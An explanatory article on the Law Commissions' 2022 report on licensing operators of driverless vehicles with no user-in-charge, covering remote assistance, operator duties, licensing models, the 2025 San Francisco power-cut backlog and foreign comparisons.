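# Licensed operators for vehicles with no user-in-charge: the Law Commissions' 2022 report and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

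## The review and the idea of a vehicle with no user-in-charge

Road traffic law in Great Britain relies on the driver. A driver must steer and brake with care, keep to the speed limit and stop at red lights. The driver also has duties beyond driving, such as insuring the vehicle, keeping it roadworthy, making sure children wear seat belts and reporting collisions to the police. Automated vehicles, which can drive themselves for at least part of a journey with nobody controlling or monitoring them, disrupt this arrangement because some will travel empty or with only passengers. Nobody on board these vehicles has any legal responsibility for them, but somebody still has to insure them, maintain them and move them when they stop in the wrong place.

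In January 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform, published *Automated Vehicles*. Some self-driving vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person on board who could take the controls but is not driving. The report proposed that a licensed organisation, called a NUIC ("no user-in-charge") operator, should oversee any vehicle on a public road that has neither a driver nor a user-in-charge. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 later gave ministers the power to create a licensing scheme through regulations.

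Existing law separates the rules on how manufacturers build vehicles from the rules on how drivers behave, and international agreements do the same. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that carry out the whole driving task, does not fit this division because it is a piece of equipment in the vehicle and also determines how the vehicle behaves in traffic.

### Who ran the review

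The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit set up by the transport and business departments, requested the review in 2018. One of its main questions was who should count as the "driver" or responsible person. It did not ask whether automation is a good thing, and the Commissions took no position on that. It asked them to concentrate on passenger transport rather than freight, a limit that later caused some trouble. Nobody had asked the Commissions before to reform the law ahead of a technology, and they left regulators more discretion than they would have thought right for a mature industry.

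The Law Commissions consulted three times. Their November 2018 paper covered safety assurance, civil and criminal liability, and road rules written for human readers, and it drew 178 written responses. The October 2019 paper, on passenger services with no driver, drew 109. The December 2020 paper set out a regulatory framework and drew 117. The review team also held more than 350 meetings. The Commissions published their joint report, with 75 recommendations, on 26 January 2022.

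Nicholas Paines QC (now KC) was the law commissioner for public law in England and Wales, and he spoke for his Commission at each of these stages. In the Law Commission's 2018 announcement of the first consultation, he asked how to let the technology flourish while keeping the public safe. His statement on the final report, in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, does not mention operators. In it he spoke of "an unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance of automated vehicles" and of putting accessibility first, especially for older and disabled people.

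The recommendations are those of the two Commissions, not Paines's personal views. Each Commission had five commissioners in January 2022, and a team of lawyers and researchers from both bodies worked on the text. David Bartos, the Scottish commissioner who spoke beside Paines, called it "our joint report with the Law Commission". The recommendations were not government policy, because the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments still had to decide which to accept. The transport minister, Trudy Harrison, described the work as an independent report that her department had funded.

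### The self-driving threshold and the three legal actors

Under the 2022 scheme, responsibility moves away from the driver only if an authorisation authority is satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally even if no individual is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. A self-driving vehicle may still require a human to take over, which it signals with a "transition demand". This alert uses light, sound and vibration, and gives the person in the driving seat enough time to work out what is happening outside. If that person does nothing, the vehicle must reduce the danger, at a minimum by stopping.

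To count as self-driving, a vehicle must not depend on someone noticing trouble without an alert. *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's short overview of their joint report, explains that it is unrealistic to expect a person who has stopped watching the road to cope with a tyre blow-out or a road-closed sign.

Three legal actors take over what the driver used to do.

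- The **authorised self-driving entity (ASDE)** is the manufacturer or software developer, or a partnership of the two, that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation and answers for how it drives itself. It must have played a close part in assessing the vehicle's safety, and it needs enough money to respond to regulators and to organise a recall.
- The **user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle and in position to control it, who is not driving while a self-driving feature is engaged. This person must be qualified and fit to drive and keeps the duties that do not arise from the driving itself.
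- The **NUIC operator** is the licensed organisation that oversees journeys for which the vehicle needs no such person. Its staff do not watch the road on the vehicle's behalf. They respond when the vehicle meets a problem it cannot handle.

A single trip in one car can involve all three. Suppose a woman owns a car with two self-driving features, one for motorways and one that parks the car in certain public car parks. She drives from home to the motorway with her young son, and until then she is an ordinary driver. On the motorway she switches on the first feature and becomes a user-in-charge, so she can take her eyes off the road. If the car then breaks the speed limit, the police cannot prosecute her for it. Instead, an in-use regulator, the body that monitors automated vehicles once they are on the road, takes the matter up with the ASDE and can impose sanctions. She is still responsible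 for the insurance and for her son's seat belt.

Shortly before her exit, the car issues a transition demand, and she takes the wheel and becomes a driver again. Even if she had ignored the demand or slept through it, she would have lost her immunity and regained a driver's obligations when the transition period ended.

At the car park she and her son get out, and she starts the parking feature with nobody in the car. The ASDE is still responsible for how the car drives, but a NUIC operator must oversee it, either from a remote centre or through staff in the car park. In a confined setting like this, the Commissions would leave insurance and roadworthiness to the car's user, whereas an operator running a fleet of driverless taxis would normally take on those duties too. If the car hits someone while driving itself, on the motorway or in the car park, the insurer pays the victim directly under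 the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the victim need not prove that anybody was at fault.

The example works because the permission to do without a user-in-charge belongs to a feature. The authority would authorise the vehicle as a whole, since consultees had insisted that an automated driving system is safe only as part of a particular vehicle. It would then specify each self-driving feature, describe the conditions in which that feature may operate (its "operational design domain"), such as a type of road, a town, daylight or dry weather, and say whether the feature needs a user-in-charge. The Commissions use "NUIC vehicle" for any vehicle equipped with a no-user-in-charge (NUIC) feature, which may include pods without steering wheels. Such a vehicle needs an operator only while that feature is engaged.

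The Commissions also had to decide whether the ASDE and the operator should be one organisation. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, had proposed making a single "Automated Driving Provider" responsible for everything. With a single provider, two companies cannot blame each other if something goes wrong. Several consultees in Britain worried that a separate ASDE and operator would do so. When a software update fails, for instance, the fault may lie in the update, which is the ASDE's responsibility, or in how the operator installed it.

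The Commissions, however, feared that requiring one organisation to hold both roles would give a few large developers a monopoly of driverless passenger and freight services. Their scheme allows this arrangement but does not require it. They expected it to be common in the early days.

### From passenger services to every vehicle

The original plan did not include an operator. In 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission proposed the user-in-charge. Developers, many of whom planned to supervise vehicles from remote control centres, asked whether the person in the centre could be the user-in-charge. In the full 2019 paper the Commissions ruled this out by deciding that a user-in-charge had to be in the vehicle or in direct sight of it. They did not object to remote supervision but thought it a different activity with different problems. By 2022 they had also dropped "in direct sight",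 so a worker walking beside a driverless refuse lorry would belong to the operator's side of the scheme.

The Commissions had ruled out the remote user-in-charge and needed someone else to be responsible, but their first proposal covered only passenger services. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019), a summary of the second paper, introduced "highly automated road passenger services", or HARPS. Any business that carried passengers for hire or reward in vehicles without a driver or user-in-charge would need an operator's licence under a single national system. The existing categories of taxi, private hire vehicle and bus were unsuitable because apps and ride-sharing had already made them harder to tell apart, more than 300 local authorities shared the licensing of taxis and private hire, and the rules relied heavily on the driver.

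The licence would not cover privately owned vehicles. The person who kept the vehicle, presumably its registered keeper, would have to insure it, keep it roadworthy, install safety-critical software updates, report accidents and remove it if it blocked the road. The Commissions suspected that this might be too much for a private individual, so they asked about a reserve power to make owners buy supervision and maintenance from a licensed provider.

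The Commissions used a six-month threshold to distinguish passenger services from private cars. A company that leased out a driverless car would need an operator's licence unless the customer had exclusive use of it for an initial period of at least six months. A car on a five-month lease would therefore have had a licensed operator, while the keeper of the same car on a seven-month lease would have been responsible for its software and upkeep. If the customer on the longer lease then rented the car out through a website, the Commissions thought that whoever ran the rental service would need a licence.

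Consultees welcomed licensing but disliked the split into two regimes. They found the tests for telling the regimes apart too complex, especially for short leases and peer-to-peer lending. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in its *response to Law Commission Consultation Paper 245*, expected companies to design products to fit one legal category or the other when they should be designing for users. Consultees also complained about the treatment of freight. The terms of reference focused on passengers, but a van with nobody in it can block a junction just as a taxi can, and the pandemic had raised interest in driverless deliveries.

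Most fundamentally, consultees doubted that private owners had the skills to oversee a vehicle, secure it against hackers and keep its software up to date, and they wanted professionals to do that work.

The Commissions conceded all of these points. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2020), which summarises the third paper, proposed that every vehicle travelling on a public road without a user-in-charge should have a licensed operator, at least initially, whether it carried passengers or parcels and whether a company or a family owned it. The full proposal also covered snow ploughs. A private person could still own such a vehicle but would have to contract with an operator for supervision and maintenance. All operators would share a basic set of safety duties, and passenger or freight services would have extra ones. Ministers would be able to make regulations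 passing some duties back to owners once that was safe.

Of the 74 respondents who answered the question, 58 agreed, 4 disagreed and 12 gave some other answer. That is strong support, but respondents to the consultation were self-selected, 43 of the 117 did not answer this question, and many of those in favour saw the rule as temporary. The insurer Aviva agreed for the short term but expected a review once private citizens could use the technology safely. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, wanted owning an automated vehicle to feel much like owning any other. Others worried that owners would have to buy insurance and maintenance through an operator at needless cost.

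In 2022 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission kept the universal rule. They pointed out that most registered keepers today are drivers, but that a car that needs no user-in-charge will appeal to people who cannot drive because of age or disability, and who may be badly placed to take on complex technical duties. The argument is more convincing for software and security than for insurance, which a person can buy without being able to drive. The Commissions allowed for that difference by letting each licence set which duties the operator takes on and which stay with the keeper.

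The Law Commissions recommended making the operator mandatory. Under Recommendation 50, it would be a crime to use a vehicle in public with neither a driver nor a user-in-charge unless the vehicle had a feature authorised for such use in the conditions at the time and a licensed NUIC operator was in place to oversee it.

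## What the operator must do during a journey and after an incident

A vehicle with nobody in charge on board will sometimes stop because its software cannot determine what to do next. Under the 2022 scheme, the operator's staff must then help it. The Commissions called this work "oversight".

The Law Commissions' third consultation paper had called this duty "supervision", and it was the most disputed part of the operator proposal. In a widely used taxonomy of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, a human driver supervises a car that has only driver assistance by watching the road and correcting the system. The Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), an analysis of the responses to that paper, records the objections. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States,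 said that a vehicle that drives itself should not have a human who must monitor the system and correct its errors. Wayve, a British developer, asked whether supervision meant passively following the fleet's movements or actively controlling the fleet, for example by routing vehicles around an accident. Another respondent, Nova Modus, opposed any duty to supervise because it would set an unrealistic standard for the connection to the vehicle.

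The Commissions kept the idea but renamed it "oversight", which covers the tasks that staff carry out while NUIC vehicles are in use. It does not require anyone to watch each vehicle continuously.

### Remote assistance and fleet tasks

Oversight includes remote assistance. The SAE defines this as a person elsewhere giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The Law Commissions took two examples from the SAE's taxonomy.

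In one example, the vehicle comes to unannounced roadworks and cannot find a way through. The assistant gives it a new path around the site. The vehicle then follows that path, steering and braking itself.

In the other, the vehicle detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, so it stops. The assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to carry on. The assistant has only identified the object, but the vehicle will act on the answer.

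The remaining oversight tasks relate to a particular journey, and the SAE calls them "fleet operations". Staff check that a load is secure before the vehicle sets off and that somebody has paid the tolls. They manage emergencies and breakdowns, answer customers and deal with the police. Taxi and van drivers do most of these things today as part of their job.

### Where assistance ends and remote driving begins

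In remote driving, a person steers or brakes from a distance, whereas in remote assistance the automated driving system carries out the manoeuvre. Almost everyone who responded in 2021 agreed that remote driving is not self-driving. They disagreed about whether a vehicle is self-driving when a person monitors it through a screen without steering or braking.

The Commissions had first proposed to count that arrangement as self-driving. Of 70 respondents, 51 agreed with the proposal as a whole, 5 disagreed and 14 gave another answer. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) liked it because it would stop a company from labelling a junior employee the "driver" and blaming that person for its own faults.

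However, a sizeable minority objected to the treatment of monitoring, which the insurer NFU Mutual called "counter-intuitive". A vehicle could still count as self-driving if someone had to watch the road from an office, but not if they had to do so from the driving seat. Developers did not want the concession either. Mobileye said that a control room responsible for supervising the driving would turn the vehicle into a remote-controlled one. Several developers explained that their assistants would wait for alerts, much as a user-in-charge waits for a transition demand.

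These objections persuaded the Commissions to apply the same self-driving test to every vehicle, wherever the person monitoring it sits. If a vehicle is safe only because someone in an office is watching the road and ready to brake, that person is doing part of the driving, so the vehicle is not self-driving and the operator scheme does not cover it.

A service that combines self-driving with remote driving can still qualify. Suppose a delivery van drives itself on nearly all of its route but hands over to a remote driver at one awkward loading bay. The van needs a licensed operator while its NUIC feature is engaged. In its safety case, a documented argument that the operation will be safe, the operator must explain how it will do the remote driving safely.

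This line means that a company that drives its vehicles entirely from a distance needs no operator's licence, although it depends even more on good connections, suitable equipment and rested staff. The Commissions understood that the law in 2022 already allowed this, provided the remote driver was licensed and fit to drive, with proper control of the vehicle and a full view of the road. The driver could even be in another country, where British authorities would struggle to enforce the law. The Commissions considered this a potential gap, but it lay outside their terms of reference. They urged the Department for Transport to consider extending operator licensing to remote driving. The government later asked its own questions about remote staff.

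### How an assistant can cause harm

A remote assistant is not a driver, but can still hurt someone. For example, an assistant might glance at the camera feed, decide that a bag in the road is empty and tell the vehicle to proceed, when the bag is full of concrete.

P3 Mobility, another respondent, had suggested that the automated driving system should itself check whether the assistant's instruction gives it a safe and legal path. This safeguard should work fairly well at the roadworks, where the vehicle can still detect a worker standing on the suggested route. It protects much less against the concrete, because the vehicle could not identify the object, which is why it requested help.

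The Commissions compared the assistant to a banksman, the person who directs vehicles around a construction site. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, stresses that banksmen must be trained and authorised.

Assistants may also have to decide when a vehicle should break a rule. Driving on the pavement is illegal in England, but the authorities do not enforce the law against a driver who had a good reason. In the first consultation, 70 of 124 respondents (56%) thought an automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass. Several would allow this only at low speed or with a human's approval. An assistant might check through the cameras that no pedestrians were nearby before approving the manoeuvre. The Commissions doubted that anyone could write a hard rule for such cases and thought the likely outcome was to rely on the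 assistant's judgement.

That judgement will be poor if the assistant is tired, badly trained, badly equipped or responsible for too many vehicles at once. The employer largely controls these conditions.

### Running a remote operations centre

An operator does not need a remote centre, but the Commissions expected nearly all operators to use one. They described what could go wrong by drawing on a 2020 paper that human factors experts wrote for a United Nations road safety forum.

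Video and other data take up a lot of bandwidth, and the connection may lag or fail. A steady delay is a problem for anyone controlling a vehicle, and a varying delay can be worse. Any link that lets staff communicate with a vehicle may also let an attacker do so, so both the system's designer and its operator have to consider cyber-security.

Distance is hard to judge from a flat image, and people who watch events on a screen may feel less urgency and empathy. An operator can supply more information in other forms, but this may overwhelm someone who oversees several vehicles. Remote staff also report boredom, inattention, distraction and motion sickness.

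The Commissions wanted specific training, health checks and regular breaks for remote assistants, and they looked at other control rooms for comparison. Air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two-hour period. On the railways, those who run signalling and dispatching must make sure that staff are fit for the work and not fatigued while doing it. The Commissions proposed that each operator explain its own arrangements for regulators to scrutinise, rather than follow a copy of either set of rules.

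Staffing is harder to settle because in 2022 there was little information about how many vehicles one assistant could look after. Much of the commercial appeal of driverless vehicles comes from needing fewer staff, and a vehicle may go for hours without needing help. But some events cause many vehicles to need help at the same time. Writing in late 2021, the Commissions gave the examples of flash floods, queues at petrol stations and protesters on motorways. They concluded that operators must have enough staff for peak demand, not just average demand.

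The number of assistants an operator needs depends on how many vehicles ask for help at once. Suppose a fleet has 500 vehicles, and each needs one minute of help every five hours. If the requests are spread out evenly, fewer than two assistants are busy on average. If all 500 vehicles ask within the same ten minutes, the operator needs 50 assistants to keep up.

### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo describes the day in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops before crossing, and they passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Sometimes a car sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. So many requests came at once that a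 backlog formed, and some of the delayed replies added to the congestion.

Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described online videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A little after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended the service, according to Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site. It directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The fleet was running again by Sunday afternoon.

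This is good evidence for the Commissions' point about peak demand. Waymo said that the cars could handle dark traffic lights and that the queue for human confirmation caused the trouble. But it did not say how many requests it received, how many staff were working or how long the cars waited, so it is hard to know whether more staff would have solved the problem.

Waymo chose a different remedy. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and now planned to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. An operator can therefore prepare for a peak either by hiring more assistants or by changing the software so that vehicles request confirmation less often. Waymo could do both because it develops the software and runs the service. In the British scheme, an operator separate from the ASDE could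 hire more assistants but would need the ASDE to change the software.

Extra assistants would not have solved everything, either. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and staff cannot help a car they cannot reach. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them might mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if assistants deal with each vehicle separately.

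### After a collision

The Commissions listed what an operator should be able to do, but they did not write a procedure for collisions. To see how the listed items connect, suppose that a driverless taxi with two passengers knocks over a cyclist at a junction and stops across a lane of traffic.

The operator's staff first need to speak to the passengers, who may not know what has happened or whether they should get out. Respondents to the second consultation considered it essential that passengers could talk to a person. A voice link alone would not be enough for passengers with hearing loss, and some passengers with cognitive impairments would need a different kind of help.

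The cyclist and anyone who has stopped to help will also want to talk to somebody, and there is no driver at the roadside. They may be angry, distressed or in shock. The police and the ambulance crew will also need a member of staff who can answer for the vehicle. Operators can prepare for some of this. For example, Waymo said in 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars.

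Next, somebody has to move the taxi. The Commissions wanted every operator to have measures for removing vehicles that cause an obstruction, and a licence might also forbid the operator from leaving vehicles in inappropriate places. They did not prescribe a method, so the operator might send a recovery truck or a local employee, or use a remote driver. If it used a remote driver, its safety case would have to cover remote driving too.

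The operator may then have to give information to the other people involved, the police and the regulator. A collision with a cyclist would surely be reportable, but consultees disagreed about lesser events. The 2020 proposal covered "accidents and untoward events" and left the regulator to define the terms. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, a motor research centre, did not want operators to have to report every small piece of debris that a vehicle hit. Waymo found "untoward events" vague. The International Underwriting Association wanted operators to report illegal behaviour by passengers too.

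Finally, the operator should learn from the collision. The Commissions asked for links with local authorities, highway authorities and the police, so if the junction's layout had helped to hide the cyclist, the operator could tell the body that maintains it. Two road safety organisations, PACTS and TRL, wanted operators to share all critical safety lessons.

### Duties that others might share

Oversight belongs to the operator in every version of the scheme, but other duties may not. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission listed several that a regulator might write into a licence:

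- insuring the vehicle
- maintaining it, including software updates and cyber-security
- checking that the load is secure and that there are not too many passengers
- checking the route and paying tolls and charges

The 2020 proposal would have given every operator the same duties to supervise, maintain and insure its vehicles, keep their software up to date and secure, and report accidents. Of 76 respondents, 60 agreed with the whole list, 6 accepted only part of it, 9 gave some other answer and 1 rejected it entirely. Respondents expressed more disagreement in their comments than in these answers.

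The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) wanted the operator and the ASDE to share maintenance under a contract. Nova Modus thought it unreasonable to expect an operator to do complex technical maintenance. P3 Mobility was wary of giving the manufacturer too large a role, because owners might then have to use approved repairers and pay too much. Mobileye wanted private owners to maintain the ordinary parts of their vehicles themselves.

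People were similarly divided over insurance. The law firm Pinsent Masons accepted that an owner could take on the duty to insure but preferred to leave it with the operator until the technology was more familiar. The British Insurance Brokers' Association feared that a few large leasing companies would come to control both the vehicles and the insurance.

Software updates are the clearest case for sharing responsibility between the operator and the ASDE, because the ASDE is best placed to know which updates are critical to safety. The insurers and Thatcham Research insisted that an operator's duty should add to, not replace, the manufacturer's responsibility for cyber-security. BLM, a law firm, suggested that vehicles should install critical updates automatically and disable their automated functions until the updates were complete. The operator would then have much less to do and less chance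 of making a mistake.

Logistics UK, which represents freight businesses, asked who would be responsible if a badly loaded trailer made the vehicle unsafe. A remote assistant can see only what the cameras show, so an operator responsible for loading would probably need reliable people at the depot.

The Commissions concluded that no single division of duties between ASDEs, operators and owners would suit every service. Each licence would set its own division, so all three would have to know exactly what it covered. Mills & Reeve had warned that the cost of "gold plated" duties could put the vehicles out of reach of disabled users and other disadvantaged groups. BLM, by contrast, said that passing a duty to an owner who cannot carry it out may only transfer the liability.

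### Regulating the company or the person at the screen

A government can set safety standards for remote assistants, their employers or both. The Law Commissions chose employers. They thought safety might depend less on individual skill than on investment in good connections, screens and equipment, and they specified no training or qualifications for assistants. An operator would have to state how it trains its staff and show why its approach is safe. An Israeli bill of August 2021 also focused on how companies run their control centres.

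Germany puts more emphasis on the individual. Its law gives a role to a "technical supervisor". Under the 2021 rules, as the Law Commissions summarised them, the supervisor had to hold a driving licence for the type of vehicle, be a qualified engineer or certified technician in a relevant field, and complete a course offered by the manufacturer.

Germany's detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that came into force in July 2022 and that the legislature last amended in May 2026. They also require the vehicle's keeper to apply for approval of the area where the vehicle will run. The keeper must declare that the staffing and equipment requirements are met, and submit a criminal record certificate and driving records for the technical supervisor. The authority can approve the area only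 if the requirements are in fact met. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a May 2026 paper by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes technical supervision as a new subject of liability. It also notes that Germany dealt with remote driving in a separate ordinance in 2025, whereas the Commissions had left pure remote driving for the government to consider.

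France reserves "remote intervention" for an "authorised person", who must hold a driving licence for that category of vehicle. According to DGITM (2024), the transport directorate of the French ecology ministry, the 2021 decree's definition covers anyone outside the vehicle who activates or deactivates the system, or who orders, changes, interrupts or acknowledges a manoeuvre. Telling a vehicle to drive over a bag therefore seems to count as remote intervention, although the Commissions would call it assistance. For automated freight, a decree text that the French government notified to the EU also requires the authorised person to have a certificate of suitable training.

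France also gives the company some responsibility. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that the operator, the service organiser and the authorised person share criminal responsibility for safety there. The three countries therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Germany and France set at least some minimum standards in law for the individual, while the Commissions would have let each operator propose its own.

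Minimum standards are clearly useful when the danger is a bad decision by one person. A trained assistant, for example, is less likely to mistake concrete for an empty bag. But such standards would have done little in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for assistants to respond and the company had decided how often the cars should request help. The British approach addresses that kind of failure more directly. Its weakness is that regulators must judge each operator's claims about training and staffing, and in 2022 they had very little experience to compare those claims with.

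The Commissions proposed no new criminal offence for remote assistants. They feared that such an offence could be used to blame overworked or badly equipped staff and draw attention away from the organisation's failings. RoSPA had a similar worry about junior employees. Staff who drive a vehicle remotely would need the right licence and would face the same criminal liability as any other driver. Cycling UK was uneasy about moving liability away from individuals and wanted remote operators who acted culpably to remain liable for collisions under civil and criminal law.

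## How the 2022 report would license operators and enforce their duties

The licensing scheme depends on Recommendation 50, which would make it a criminal offence to use a vehicle with no user-in-charge unless it has a licensed operator. The law firm Burges Salmon agreed in principle but asked who would be "using" a vehicle that nobody was driving.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission replied that mere passengers would not be users. They expected courts to count as users the vehicle's keeper or owner, anyone acting for them, and anyone who caused the vehicle to make a journey, even someone who had taken it without consent. These answers can conflict, because a passenger who orders a driverless taxi also causes it to make a journey. The Commissions left such questions to the courts, which already interpret "use" in road traffic law according to the harm each offence is meant to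 prevent.

The offence would cover roads and other places open to the public, so a driverless lorry inside a closed port or quarry would not need a licensed operator.

Oxbotica, a developer, wanted an exemption for developers. The Commissions refused because they thought it unsafe to run trials on public roads without any safety driver. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research had argued that vehicles should pass a safety assessment before being tested on public roads. A developer could still take the safety driver out of the vehicle if a remote driver monitored it at all times and intervened when necessary.

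### What an applicant would have to show

An applicant would have to meet four requirements, which the Commissions adapted from the licensing of bus and lorry operators.

The first requirement is good repute. Convictions for serious or relevant offences count against an applicant. So does "fronting", in which an unlicensed business operates under someone else's licence. Tribunals have also objected to some "phoenix" arrangements, in which a failed company's assets pass to a new company that is not liable for the old one's debts.

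The applicant would also need enough money to maintain its vehicles and control centres, make any improvements a regulator demands and pay penalties. The government would set the amount, which should be lower for a small fleet or a dedicated low-speed route. Insurance could count towards it.

Thirdly, the applicant must run its operation from one or more centres in Great Britain. Regulators would find it very hard to inspect a centre overseas or hold its owner to account.

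The Commissions rethought the last requirement, professional competence, more than any other. A bus operator must have a transport manager, who usually proves competence by passing a written exam. No such exam existed for automated vehicles, and several consultees doubted that one person could have all the necessary skills. The Commissions decided to ask for a documented safety management system instead. It would define the role of everyone whose work affects safety, from remote assistants to senior managers, state the competence each role requires, and explain how staff can escalate a concern.

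According to the Law Commissions' analysis of the consultation, most respondents liked this idea, but some had reservations. BLM thought that naming a qualified transport manager could encourage accountability. PACTS and TRL warned that a written system is not enough unless the company puts it into practice.

The applicant would also submit a safety case, made up of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. An operator might claim, for example, that an assistant will answer any vehicle within 20 seconds. It might offer a simulation of a busy evening as evidence, and would then have to argue that the simulation is realistic.

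The safety case would have to cover oversight, incidents, maintenance, software updates, cyber-security, data and any reliance on remote driving. It would also set out how the operator would learn from mistakes. An operator could subcontract some of this work but would have to show how it would check the quality of the subcontractors' work.

### Setting the duties and granting the licence

After considering the safety case, the regulator would write the operator's duties into the licence as conditions, because services differ too much for a single list. For example, a company that owns a fleet of driverless taxis has more reason to insure its vehicles than one that oversees cars only while they park themselves. The drawback is that nobody could learn a particular operator's duties from the legislation alone.

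Consultees disagreed about who should run the licensing. Of the 50 who answered, 17 chose the traffic commissioners, who already license bus and lorry operators. Many companies would run both driverless and conventional vehicles and would prefer to deal with one body. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, added that the traffic commissioners were less likely to be captured by the industry they regulated.

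Wayve doubted that the traffic commissioners had the "deep technical capability" to judge an automated operation, and wanted the in-use regulator to license operators instead. Others suggested the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency or the Department for Transport. Transport for London (TfL) accepted national licensing for basic safety but wanted local control over passenger and freight services.

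Recommendation 60 would leave the choice between these bodies to the Secretary of State for Transport, who would be responsible for the work and could allocate it. The Commissions suspected that the first operators would also be ASDEs, so the authorisation authority might grant licences at first and the in-use regulator might enforce them. Once licensing became routine, it could be combined with bus and lorry licensing. This is a sensible way to use scarce expertise, but it left applicants in 2022 unsure who would assess them.

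### A developer that runs its own taxi service

In the simplest of the four models of operation the Commissions described, one company is both ASDE and operator. A developer that wanted to run driverless taxis in Leeds, for example, would make one application to the authorisation authority, with a joint safety case covering the vehicle and the service. If satisfied, the authority would authorise the vehicle, specify its NUIC features, register the company as the ASDE and grant the operator's licence. The company would normally insure and maintain the taxis itself.

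Combining the roles also makes enforcement easier. If the taxis keep failing to make way for ambulances, the cause might be the software, poor advice from remote assistants, or both. The regulator can order the company to fix the problem without first working out which role caused it.

The taxi company would also need an interim passenger permit. Taxi, private hire and bus laws were written for vehicles with drivers, so without reform a driverless service might be illegal or entirely unregulated. Under Recommendations 61 and 62, UK, Scottish or Welsh ministers could grant a permit that exempted the service from those laws, and an operator's licence would forbid passenger services without one. A service that resembled a taxi or private hire service would need the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it ran. One that resembled a bus would need the local transport authority's consent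 where that authority franchised its buses. Ministers would also have to consult highway authorities and the emergency services, and an advisory panel would have to agree that the service was likely to add to knowledge about serving older and disabled people. The permit holder would publish a yearly report on accessibility and on how it protected passengers. The Commissions suggested that permits last no more than three years, with no automatic renewal, because they wanted evidence before designing permanent rules.

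### A separate operator of delivery pods

In the second model, one company develops the vehicle and another operates it. The Commissions thought this might suit light, slow delivery pods that mainly use paths shared with pedestrians.

The developer applies for authorisation before the operator applies for a licence, or at the same time. The developer's safety case must specify how an operator should oversee and maintain the pods, and the authorisation authority must approve those specifications. A delivery company that has agreed to take the pods applies for the operator's licence with its own safety case, which shows how it will follow the specifications and keep the operation safe overall. The company must insure and maintain the pods unless the developer has stated that a duty is unnecessary or has undertaken to carry it out itself. The regulator records this division of duties in the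 licence.

One worry was that separate companies would blame each other. The British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association, for example, did not want a fleet operator to become liable for a faulty navigation system just because the operator had chosen the destination. Cycling UK thought that having separate entities made the law needlessly complex. It suggested one publicly run operator for all driverless vehicles, like Network Rail, which manages the railway infrastructure.

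The accountancy firm KPMG expected separate operators to bring in private capital, increase competition and improve customer service. Pinsent Masons replied that the competition might be "a mere illusion", because large manufacturers could still take both roles.

The Commissions had good reason to allow the roles to be separated, because a rule that combined them would exclude any delivery company that could not develop its own vehicles. Pinsent Masons is right, though, that allowing separation does not guarantee competition. Written conditions also help to assign blame, because they specify in advance who must install an update. The regulator would still have to investigate why a particular update failed.

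The Commissions proposed no extra duties for freight. They had not consulted specifically on it, and thought that automated loading and the coupling of trailers needed separate study.

### A privately owned car

A blind woman who buys a car that can make whole journeys without a user-in-charge would not apply for a licence herself. A company that wants to oversee cars of that type would apply, with a safety case showing how it will meet the ASDE's specifications. She would then need an arrangement with that company before using the car's NUIC feature in public.

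The Commissions thought the operator might have to install software updates and carry out maintenance checks as well as provide oversight, at least in the early stages. The licence could leave other duties, possibly including insurance, with the owner.

KPMG objected to making owners pay a third party for supervision and maintenance. It thought owners should be able to do both themselves, and that the requirement could price people out of the market. The British Insurance Brokers' Association wanted people who leased a car to arrange their own cover, because competition between insurers would keep premiums down.

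TfL asked whether owners who took over technical duties would have to prove their competence under a separate scheme. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders found it hard to see how an owner could supervise a driverless car remotely.

The case for requiring an operator is strongest for oversight duties, because an owner who is asleep or at work cannot guide an empty car around roadworks. Of 71 respondents, 45 supported the 2020 proposal to let ministers transfer duties to owners, 10 opposed it and 16 gave another answer. The 2022 scheme allows much of the same flexibility through licence conditions.

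### Valet parking in a public car park

The scheme is lightest for a NUIC feature that works only in one place, such as one that parks the car in a public car park. The company that will oversee the cars applies for the licence and submits a safety case based on the ASDE's specifications. Its licence covers only oversight, so each car's user remains responsible for insurance and roadworthiness.

The Commissions did not want licensing to be unduly onerous in public car parks, but they did not think these were easy places for automated vehicles. Children and pets spill out of cars, and parents struggle with buggies. Someone has to identify unusual objects, find a way around obstructions and respond if a car hits a person.

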